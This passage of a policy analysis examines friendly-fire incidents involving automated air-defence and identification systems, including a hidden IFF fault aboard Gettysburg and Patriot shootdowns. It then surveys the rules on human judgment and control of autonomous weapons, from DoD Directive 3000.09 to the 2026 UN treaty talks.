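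The shout of "abort" was the clearest success of the night. It was short, and the right people heard it and understood it immediately. Shouting alone is not a safeguard, though, because the person shouting may be wrong. The most insistent person on the Vincennes in 1988 was reporting that an aircraft was descending when it was not.

### Why a hidden fault is hard to catch

IFF helps a supervisor only if the supervisor knows whether it is working. When a hidden fault suppresses a friendly aircraft's reply, the screen shows no alarm or contradiction that would prompt the supervisor to check again.

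Suppose ten friendly aircraft and two enemy missiles are approaching a ship. The missiles never give a friendly reply. The IFF shows replies from 98 per cent of friendly aircraft when it is working, but only 20 per cent when it is faulty.

| State of the IFF | Friendly tracks with no reply | Missiles with no reply | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.2 | 2 | 91% |
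| Faulty | 8 | 2 | 20% |

A supervisor who reasons correctly but does not know about the fault will be 91 per cent sure that a silent track is a missile, even though four out of five such tracks are friendly.

A second check with its own hidden fault can make matters worse. Suppose Link 16 normally shows 95 per cent of friendly aircraft, independently of the IFF, but a fault reduces this to 50 per cent. A supervisor who thinks both systems are working normally will be 99.5 per cent sure that a track missing from both is a missile, when the real chance is about 33 per cent. The second check still adds some information, but it also makes the supervisor nearly certain of a conclusion that is probably wrong.

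The same fault may disable an automatic safeguard. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a post on an unofficial naval blog, explains that Gettysburg's missile system sends an encrypted IFF query before every shot and will not fire if the target gives a valid reply. The post also describes the ship's task as destroying anything not positively identified as friendly, which matches the "free" weapons control status.

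If the blog is right about the safeguard, the problem on Gettysburg was probably not just in the displays. If a fault had only hidden replies from the crew, the safeguard should still have automatically blocked the launch. Either the missile system received no valid replies, or the safeguard has exceptions that the blog does not mention.

A crew can check for a hidden fault in its identification friend or foe (IFF) system by querying an aircraft it already knows to be friendly, such as its own helicopter. If no reply appears, the crew should stop treating a missing reply as a sign of an enemy. The test takes little effort, but if the fault is intermittent, a successful result may be out of date within minutes. Commanders could also require a stricter weapons control status for aircraft whenever the IFF has recently failed. That would make the ship more vulnerable to real missiles, and it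 would work only if somebody reported the failure.

### Repairs, retraining and discipline

Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including the software problem that affected IFF. It has also started 15 training initiatives, led by the centre that develops tactics for its surface ships. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units so they could change their practices.

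The Navy has not published evidence that these measures reduce mistakes, and a senior official told Breaking Defense that he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had addressed everything that could go wrong. The software repairs probably help, since a crew with working IFF is much more likely to recognise its own aircraft. The Navy could test the repairs by flying friendly aircraft past its ships and counting the missing replies. To test the training, instructors could disable the IFF without telling a crew and record how long the crew takes to notice.

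Staffing and rest may need separate remedies. After the McCain collision and another in 2017, the Navy set stricter standards for rest between watches. John Cordle, a retired captain who worked on the standards, told WHRO that carrier strike groups do not follow them the same way. Officials also acknowledged 18,000 unfilled positions at sea.

The Navy said it had taken "accountability actions" but redacted what they were. Air Force Times reported that Hodges was relieved of command in January 2025, while The Washington Times wrote that he left after a standard two-year tour. Both may be correct, because the Navy also uses "relieved" for a routine change of command. Meanwhile, the pilot who ejected had shared an account with squadron mates, and it had spread on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be preventing it from happening again.

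### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. EurAsian Times' *Epic Survival* (2026) quotes a US Central Command statement calling it an "apparent friendly fire incident" during an Iranian attack. Early accounts blamed Kuwaiti air defences, suggesting that missiles fired from the ground had hit the jets.

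Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported a different explanation from people familiar with the matter, who believed that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. Kuwait acknowledged responsibility and both countries opened investigations, according to Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior*. Neither country appears to have published its findings. The Aviationist's *F-15E Pilot Downed Over Iran Had Also Survived Kuwaiti Friendly Fire Shootdown* (2026) reported that one of the American pilots was shot down again about a month later, over Iran, and survived.

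The change of suspect affects the case's relevance to autonomous weapons. If a ground battery had fired, investigators would need to know whether it was in automatic mode, as the Patriot batteries were when they killed Nathan White in 2003. A fighter pilot normally chooses the target and fires. The Kuwaiti pilot may still have acted on a faulty IFF result or a controller's mistaken order, but no public evidence suggests that a machine selected the American aircraft.

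The case also suggests that people can repeat an error, which is Scharre's worry about autonomous weapons. If one pilot shot down all three F-15Es, a single mistaken belief led to the loss of three aircraft, much as a mistaken belief on Gettysburg endangered three. But another pilot may notice the mistake, so Scharre's worry still applies more strongly to many weapons running the same software.

### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

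On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, off the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected, and an uncrewed boat picked him up. Two days later Central Command preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another US aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The command said Iran had launched several drones and missiles at commercial ships and American forces before the crash, and that a full investigation was under way.

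Investigators' leading theory was that the other aircraft was also an F-16, according to a New York Times report cited in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026). They had also considered whether an Iranian missile brought the jet down. Iran's armed forces said that another American F-16 had fired by mistake, but the Iranian news agency Mehr gave a conflicting account. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reported that it was also unclear whether anything had directly hit the F-16 that crashed.

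"Incorrect targeting" could describe several errors. The other pilot may have mistaken the F-16 for an Iranian aircraft or drone, or identified it correctly but selected the wrong track. A missile fired at a drone could also have homed in on the F-16, much as Hawley thinks a Patriot missile did with White's aircraft. Better identification equipment might prevent the first error, a clearer display the second, and a wider safety distance around friendly aircraft the third. All three errors can happen without an autonomous weapon, and Central Command has not said that one was involved.

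## Rules on human judgment and control, 2012 to 2026

The United States had written rules on how people should understand and control weapons with autonomous functions twelve years before Gettysburg fired on American fighters in 2024. Directive 3000.09 (Department of Defense, 2012) set up a process for reviewing such weapons, and a 2017 amendment only updated its titles and references. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, pointed out that the 2023 revision was the first major one. It lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the revision made a vague process usable without adding any major new limits.

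### What the directive requires for operators

| Subject | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Which level is appropriate |
| Interface | Trained operators can readily understand it and see which actions are theirs | How to measure understanding |
| Feedback | The console gives transparent feedback on system status | Which faults it must show, and how soon |
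| Activation and deactivation | Operators have clear procedures for both | How quickly deactivation must work |
| Training | The services certify that operators have had it, and review it periodically | Hours, exercises and pass mark |
| Testing | Tests are realistic and include an enemy who adapts | The acceptable rate of wrong engagements |
| Senior review | Three senior officials approve the weapon before development, and three before it enters service | Several kinds of weapon are exempt |

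The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the required human judgment as broad involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not as manual control of it. A captain may therefore have exercised the required judgment by approving an Aegis statement that permits automatic fire.

The interface rules address mode confusion directly. A Patriot console that did not make clear that "ready" could mean "fire" would probably violate them. But the rules require the console to be clear only to trained operators, so a service could respond to a confusing design by adding training rather than changing the console.

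The US directive does not require every autonomous weapon to have a human override. Only weapons in its "operator-supervised" category must let a person end an engagement. Any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must stop, or ask an operator, if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended. A drone that loses its radio link may therefore continue its attack, as long as it stays within those limits. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, describes the ability to intervene and override as part of the US standard, which is a stronger requirement than the directive's text contains.

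The directive requires the services to certify that operators have learned the system's capabilities and the tactics for using it. Hawley and his colleagues wanted a stricter standard for Patriot crews, who would have had to pass whole simulated engagements of known difficulty. Training must also cover the system's limitations under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. Practice with an IFF that fails silently would fit this requirement well, but the directive does not require any particular exercise.

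The Department of Defense counts human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of a weapon's failure, so a tester who follows the directive cannot dismiss a wrong shot as the crew's fault. Changes to the software after the first operational tests also require new tests. The directive's aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but nobody has published a number for those levels.

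Senior review is the most demanding step because officials must verify that crews have shown in practice that they can use the weapon with appropriate judgment. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks do not need this review if they target equipment rather than people. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx appear to fit this exemption in their usual roles. There is a reasonable case for the exemption because these weapons are old, well known and often the only defence against a fast missile. But a Patriot system in such a role, operating in automatic mode, killed Nathan White. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on design, training and testing.

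The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In 2023, an official would not discuss individual weapons. Congress has since required annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notice of any waiver.

### What "appropriate" leaves undefined

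The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". The US government called the term flexible in a 2018 paper, saying the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The directive also sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise.

Some of the directive's defined terms are also unclear in borderline cases. In an example from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they may, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous under the directive, although software now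 determines which tanks belonged to the formation.

The directive applies only to weapon systems, which probably excludes much target-recommendation software, including software that staff may have used to choose the targets struck in Iran. An armed force could therefore follow every clause on missiles and still fire them at targets taken from a database that nobody had checked.

On 5 June 2026 the president ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI but also for systems that people can monitor and correct. There seems to be no public report of an updated directive, although the department may have issued one. The law gives it 30 days to notify the congressional defence committees of a change.

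Senator Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, warned that a rushed rewrite of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). He also thought an enemy might deliberately trigger such an accident so that a host country would close its bases to American forces. Annual reviews could improve the directive if the department used them to add lessons from accidents, but they could also weaken it a little each year.

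### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on UK policy. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained "meaningful" with two cases that almost everyone would reject: a machine that uses force with no human control, and a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation.

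Campaigners and diplomats took up the phrase quickly, partly because it left room for disagreement about what lay between those extremes. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make it more exact in 2018. They proposed two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
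- *Tracing*: at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

The loss of the Tornado in 2003 fails the tracking condition. Commanders wanted to stop Iraqi missiles, but Patriot's broad criteria also matched a descending British jet. Tracing is harder to judge, because it requires somebody to have enough understanding and each person had only part of it. The lieutenant who fired had just finished training and did not understand how broad the criteria were. Some of the engineers knew the software's weaknesses but not which aircraft would be flying home to Kuwait that night.

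On this account, human control does not require a person at the console, since an automatic gun with a narrow task could satisfy both conditions. Having a person there is also not enough, because a system in which someone approves a strike every few seconds could fail both. This account fits the accident record much better than counting the people in the loop does. But it gives regulators no threshold, so two governments could agree on both conditions and still disagree about whether a given weapon meets them.

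### A flexible standard or a binding one

The United States defends its flexible standard on practical grounds. A ship's crew may have only a few seconds to respond to a supersonic missile, while staff planning a strike may have days, so a rule strict enough for the planners could leave the ship defenceless. American diplomats add that the law already requires human judgment in distinguishing civilians from combatants, weighing expected harm to civilians and taking precautions. They also argue that fixed standards would put countries that follow them at a disadvantage against enemies that do not.

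The aftermath of the Patriot shootdowns supports part of the American case for flexibility. When the Air Force required permission for every shot, it protected friendly aircraft but left Patriot nearly useless against ballistic missiles. But under pressure, commanders tend to use flexibility to reduce oversight. If CNN's sources are right about the Minab strike, commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence because they were in a hurry. A standard with no minimum gives a junior officer little to cite when asking them to wait.

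In March 2026 the US delegation to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Good faith would not have distinguished the safe crews from the dangerous ones in these cases, because the captain of the Vincennes and the Patriot lieutenant both seem to have sincerely believed they were under attack. "Care" is a more useful standard, because investigators can ask which checks a careful crew would have made.

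At the same session, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The standard would apply from a weapon's design to its use. A president can order a new national policy within 90 days, whereas a treaty is harder to change and applies to every state that joins. A treaty could also help an officer who wants to refuse an unsafe order. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado supports covering a weapon's whole life, since it traced much of the error to decisions made long before the engagement.

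A treaty that only required human control might have prevented few of these accidents, because people decided to fire on Flight 655, the Tornado and the jets returning to the Truman. To prevent more of them, the treaty would have to specify the conditions for effective control, such as time to decide, a source of information independent of the weapon, and evidence that crews can use both. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because an inspector examining the equipment in peacetime could not tell which settings a commander would choose in war.

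### The Red Cross's prohibitions and limits

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target human beings and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. These weapons could be used only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and people would have to supervise them and be able to intervene in time.

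The main advantage of the limits is that some of them do not depend on somebody noticing an error in the last few seconds. A ban on attacks near civilians would have ruled out sending the Molniya to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, whatever target the drone then selected. The limits also suit weapons whose operators lose the link after launch.

The proposed rules would do less to protect friendly aircraft. They allow attacks on missiles, and Patriot attacked friendly fighters because it had displayed them as missiles. The ban on unpredictable weapons might have covered Patriot in 2003, given its known false tracks, but a government could have argued that the system was predictable in most conditions. Applying the ban would require someone to decide how much unexplained behaviour is too much, and governments may keep the test results secret.

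### Control before the engagement

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how air forces choose targets, argued in 2019 that the debate focuses too much on the person who releases the weapon. A pilot who drops a guided bomb on coordinates may never see the target or know why a headquarters selected it. Intelligence staff, lawyers, planners and commanders have already made most of the decisions. On this view, an armed force controls its weapons through design, command and operation across the whole organisation.

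This describes the accidents well. Better return routes might have saved Nathan White, and a better plan for the returning jets might have prevented the Gettysburg shootdown. It also sets more realistic expectations of operators, who cannot correct every mistake made in the months of work beforehand.

However, spreading control across many people can also hide the fact that nobody is exercising it. An organisation with analysts, databases and a formal process put the school in Minab on the target list, and each person may have assumed that someone else had checked the building. Distributed control needs someone with the duty to confirm that the parts of the process fit together, and the authority to stop the attack if they don't.

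### Certifying weapons instead of watching them

Mary Cummings, whose experiments tested how people supervise missiles and drones, proposed "meaningful human certification" in 2019. She thinks people make too many errors under stress to serve as the main safeguard. She would instead require autonomous weapons to be protected against hacking and rigorously tested to show that they perform better than people would in similar circumstances. People would remain responsible for approving the design and deciding where to use it.

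The 737 MAX case supports her demand for realistic tests, because Boeing's simulator trials left out the faulty sensor that confused the real crews. Patriot's testers found errors, but its developers relied on operators to make up for them, so a certificate would have helped only if somebody had been willing to withhold it.

Measuring rare errors also takes many trials. In 2003, Patriot shot down about one coalition aircraft per 20,000 flights. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a new system is safer than that, testers would need about 60,000 flights past it without a wrong engagement, because a system with Patriot's error rate would have a 5 per cent chance of passing such a test. That is 1.5 times as many flights as the coalition flew in the whole invasion. Simulations can supply that many flights, but they include only the faults their designers know about, and Raytheon's trainer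 could not reproduce Patriot's false tracks.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further than Cummings and argues that machines might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do, because a robot has no fear or anger and can hold fire at the risk of its own destruction. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

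Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger officer, made the kind of human error Arkin has in mind. In Afghanistan in 2009, after 20 hours of fighting, his snipers and machine-gunners all reported an enemy in the same place, and radio intercepts seemed to confirm this. He ordered them to fire, and two of his own men were wounded. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) accepts that software which flagged contradictions might have helped. He still wants a person to decide in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

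Ramos is less concerned about autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where he thinks objects are easy to tell apart. Past accidents cast doubt on this, since Patriot mistook aircraft for missiles over Iraq and Kuwait, and Gettysburg's crew did the same over the Red Sea. Even when few objects are in the sky, each may appear only as a dot on a screen.

Arkin's best evidence is the Vincennes, where the ship's computers had the correct altitude while frightened people reported a false one. A machine that does not need to protect itself could also have waited longer than the Patriot lieutenant did. But a Patriot battery protects the soldiers inside it, so a machine would still have to weigh their lives against those of the aircraft's crew. Supporting Arkin's claim would require error rates for people and machines facing the same tracks under the same rules, and nobody has published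 them.

### When the operator misunderstood the weapon

The law of war judges an attacker by the information reasonably available at the time. An honest and reasonable mistake about a target is therefore often lawful, even if it kills civilians. When an operator misunderstood a weapon, each party's legal position is roughly as follows.

| Party | Usual test | Effect of an honest misunderstanding |
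|---|---|---|
| Operator | Most war crimes require intent and knowledge | Usually no war crime, though discipline for negligence is possible |
| Commander | Ordered a crime, or failed to prevent or punish one he or she knew or should have known about | Often no liability, because the operator committed no crime |
| State | Its forces broke international law | It may owe reparations even if no individual is guilty |
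| Manufacturer | Product or negligence law | American courts have blocked claims arising from combat |

The commander's legal position is the most awkward, because command responsibility developed for officers whose soldiers commit crimes, and a weapon cannot commit one. If the operator was innocently mistaken, a prosecutor has to show that the commander personally did something criminal, such as deploying a weapon among civilians when it was known to be unreliable. Some international courts have accepted recklessness as enough for guilt in attacks on civilians, so a commander who ignored a warning is in a much worse position than an operator whose equipment concealed a fault. A United Nations mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime, but no court has tested that finding.

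In 2015, an American gunship crew in Kunduz, Afghanistan, mistook a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières for a building held by the Taliban and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, saying that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. No autonomous weapon was involved, but prosecutors would face the same problem of showing intent if one had been.

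Compensation does not always depend on blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Relatives had also sued the government and companies that helped build Aegis, but an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case in 1992, largely because the claims arose from combat. The lawsuit over the Key Largo crash, in which a jury found Tesla partly at fault, faced no such barrier. Lawsuits therefore put less pressure on arms makers than on carmakers to fix a confusing control.

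A duty to prepare operators properly could close part of this gap. Investigators would then ask who approved the training, the display and the release of the weapon, as well as what the operator believed. The directive already assigns most of these tasks to specific officials, but a breach of department policy is not a crime under international law.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon clashed over these limits with Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. Anthropic refused to allow the use of its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the government blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The Pentagon wanted access for "any lawful use". The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI, another AI company, referred instead to existing policy on human control.

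The Pentagon makes a serious argument that elected governments are accountable for military decisions, and that a force that needs a supplier's permission to use a tool could lose it in the middle of a war. The June memorandum therefore calls for contracts that prohibit companies from disabling or materially changing AI systems without the government's knowledge and approval.

The argument for letting suppliers set limits is that US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so a contract may be the only firm restriction. A contract that only refers to the policy may offer less protection when the policy changes, unless it specifies which version applies. Makers can also know about faults that users do not. The Raytheon employee who shouted at soldiers in Kuwait not to shoot needed them to listen, but he did not need to be able to switch Patriot off. A duty to report dangerous faults, and to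 pause the affected function until someone in command responds, might keep the benefit of the maker's knowledge without giving a company a veto over a war.

### The Senate text and the new command

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. Its main requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), are that systems allow supervision, include a way to intervene or end an engagement, give operators adequate monitoring data and record how they select targets. The draft also requires "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, an idea that Senator Mark Kelly had promoted (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

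The supervision rule would go further than the directive and might be hard to apply to drones that lose contact with their operators. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so Congress would probably have to decide which aim takes priority when an enemy jams the radio.

The draft's most promising idea is a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A shared record would have cost almost nothing in 2003, and it could have warned the Patriot units in Kuwait about the false tracks that a battery in Jordan had seen, as long as units reported honestly and crews elsewhere could read it. Testing may be the draft's weak point, because the draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's test office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

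The draft still needed approval by both chambers and the president's signature. It also called for a command for robotics and autonomous systems. At the end of November, the Pentagon was still seeking legislation for its own version of that command, which suggests that at least this part of the draft had not become law.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. It is meant to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo dated 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal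 Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

The plan includes new career fields for people who work with robots, which could address Hawley's complaint that the Army moved Patriot operators on before they had mastered the job. But the mission statement in the memo focuses on scale, cost and speed, and does not mention supervision. A command that both buys weapons and trains their operators could fix a confusing control quickly, but it could also be tempted to accept the control to meet a delivery date.

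### Geneva: "elaborate", not "negotiate"

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular arms. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. Jurist reported that by the convention's review conference in November 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

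Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes in detail what followed, from a pro-treaty standpoint. As the last session ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November, supporters accepted "an instrument" in place of "protocol". At about 2 a.m. a draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

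The mandate gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument by consensus. States will decide afterwards whether it will be legally binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

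The group can now draft provisions, and it could use the time to write down what operators need in order to understand and stop a weapon. Even a non-binding text might improve training and design in countries that wanted to follow it. But Russia and the United States can each still block a binding result, and Russia's published position is that existing law is enough.

Supporters could negotiate the treaty in a forum that does not require every state's consent, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This made those negotiations faster. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and Ukraine, which wanted to use mines again in its war with Russia, announced its withdrawal from the mine ban in 2025.
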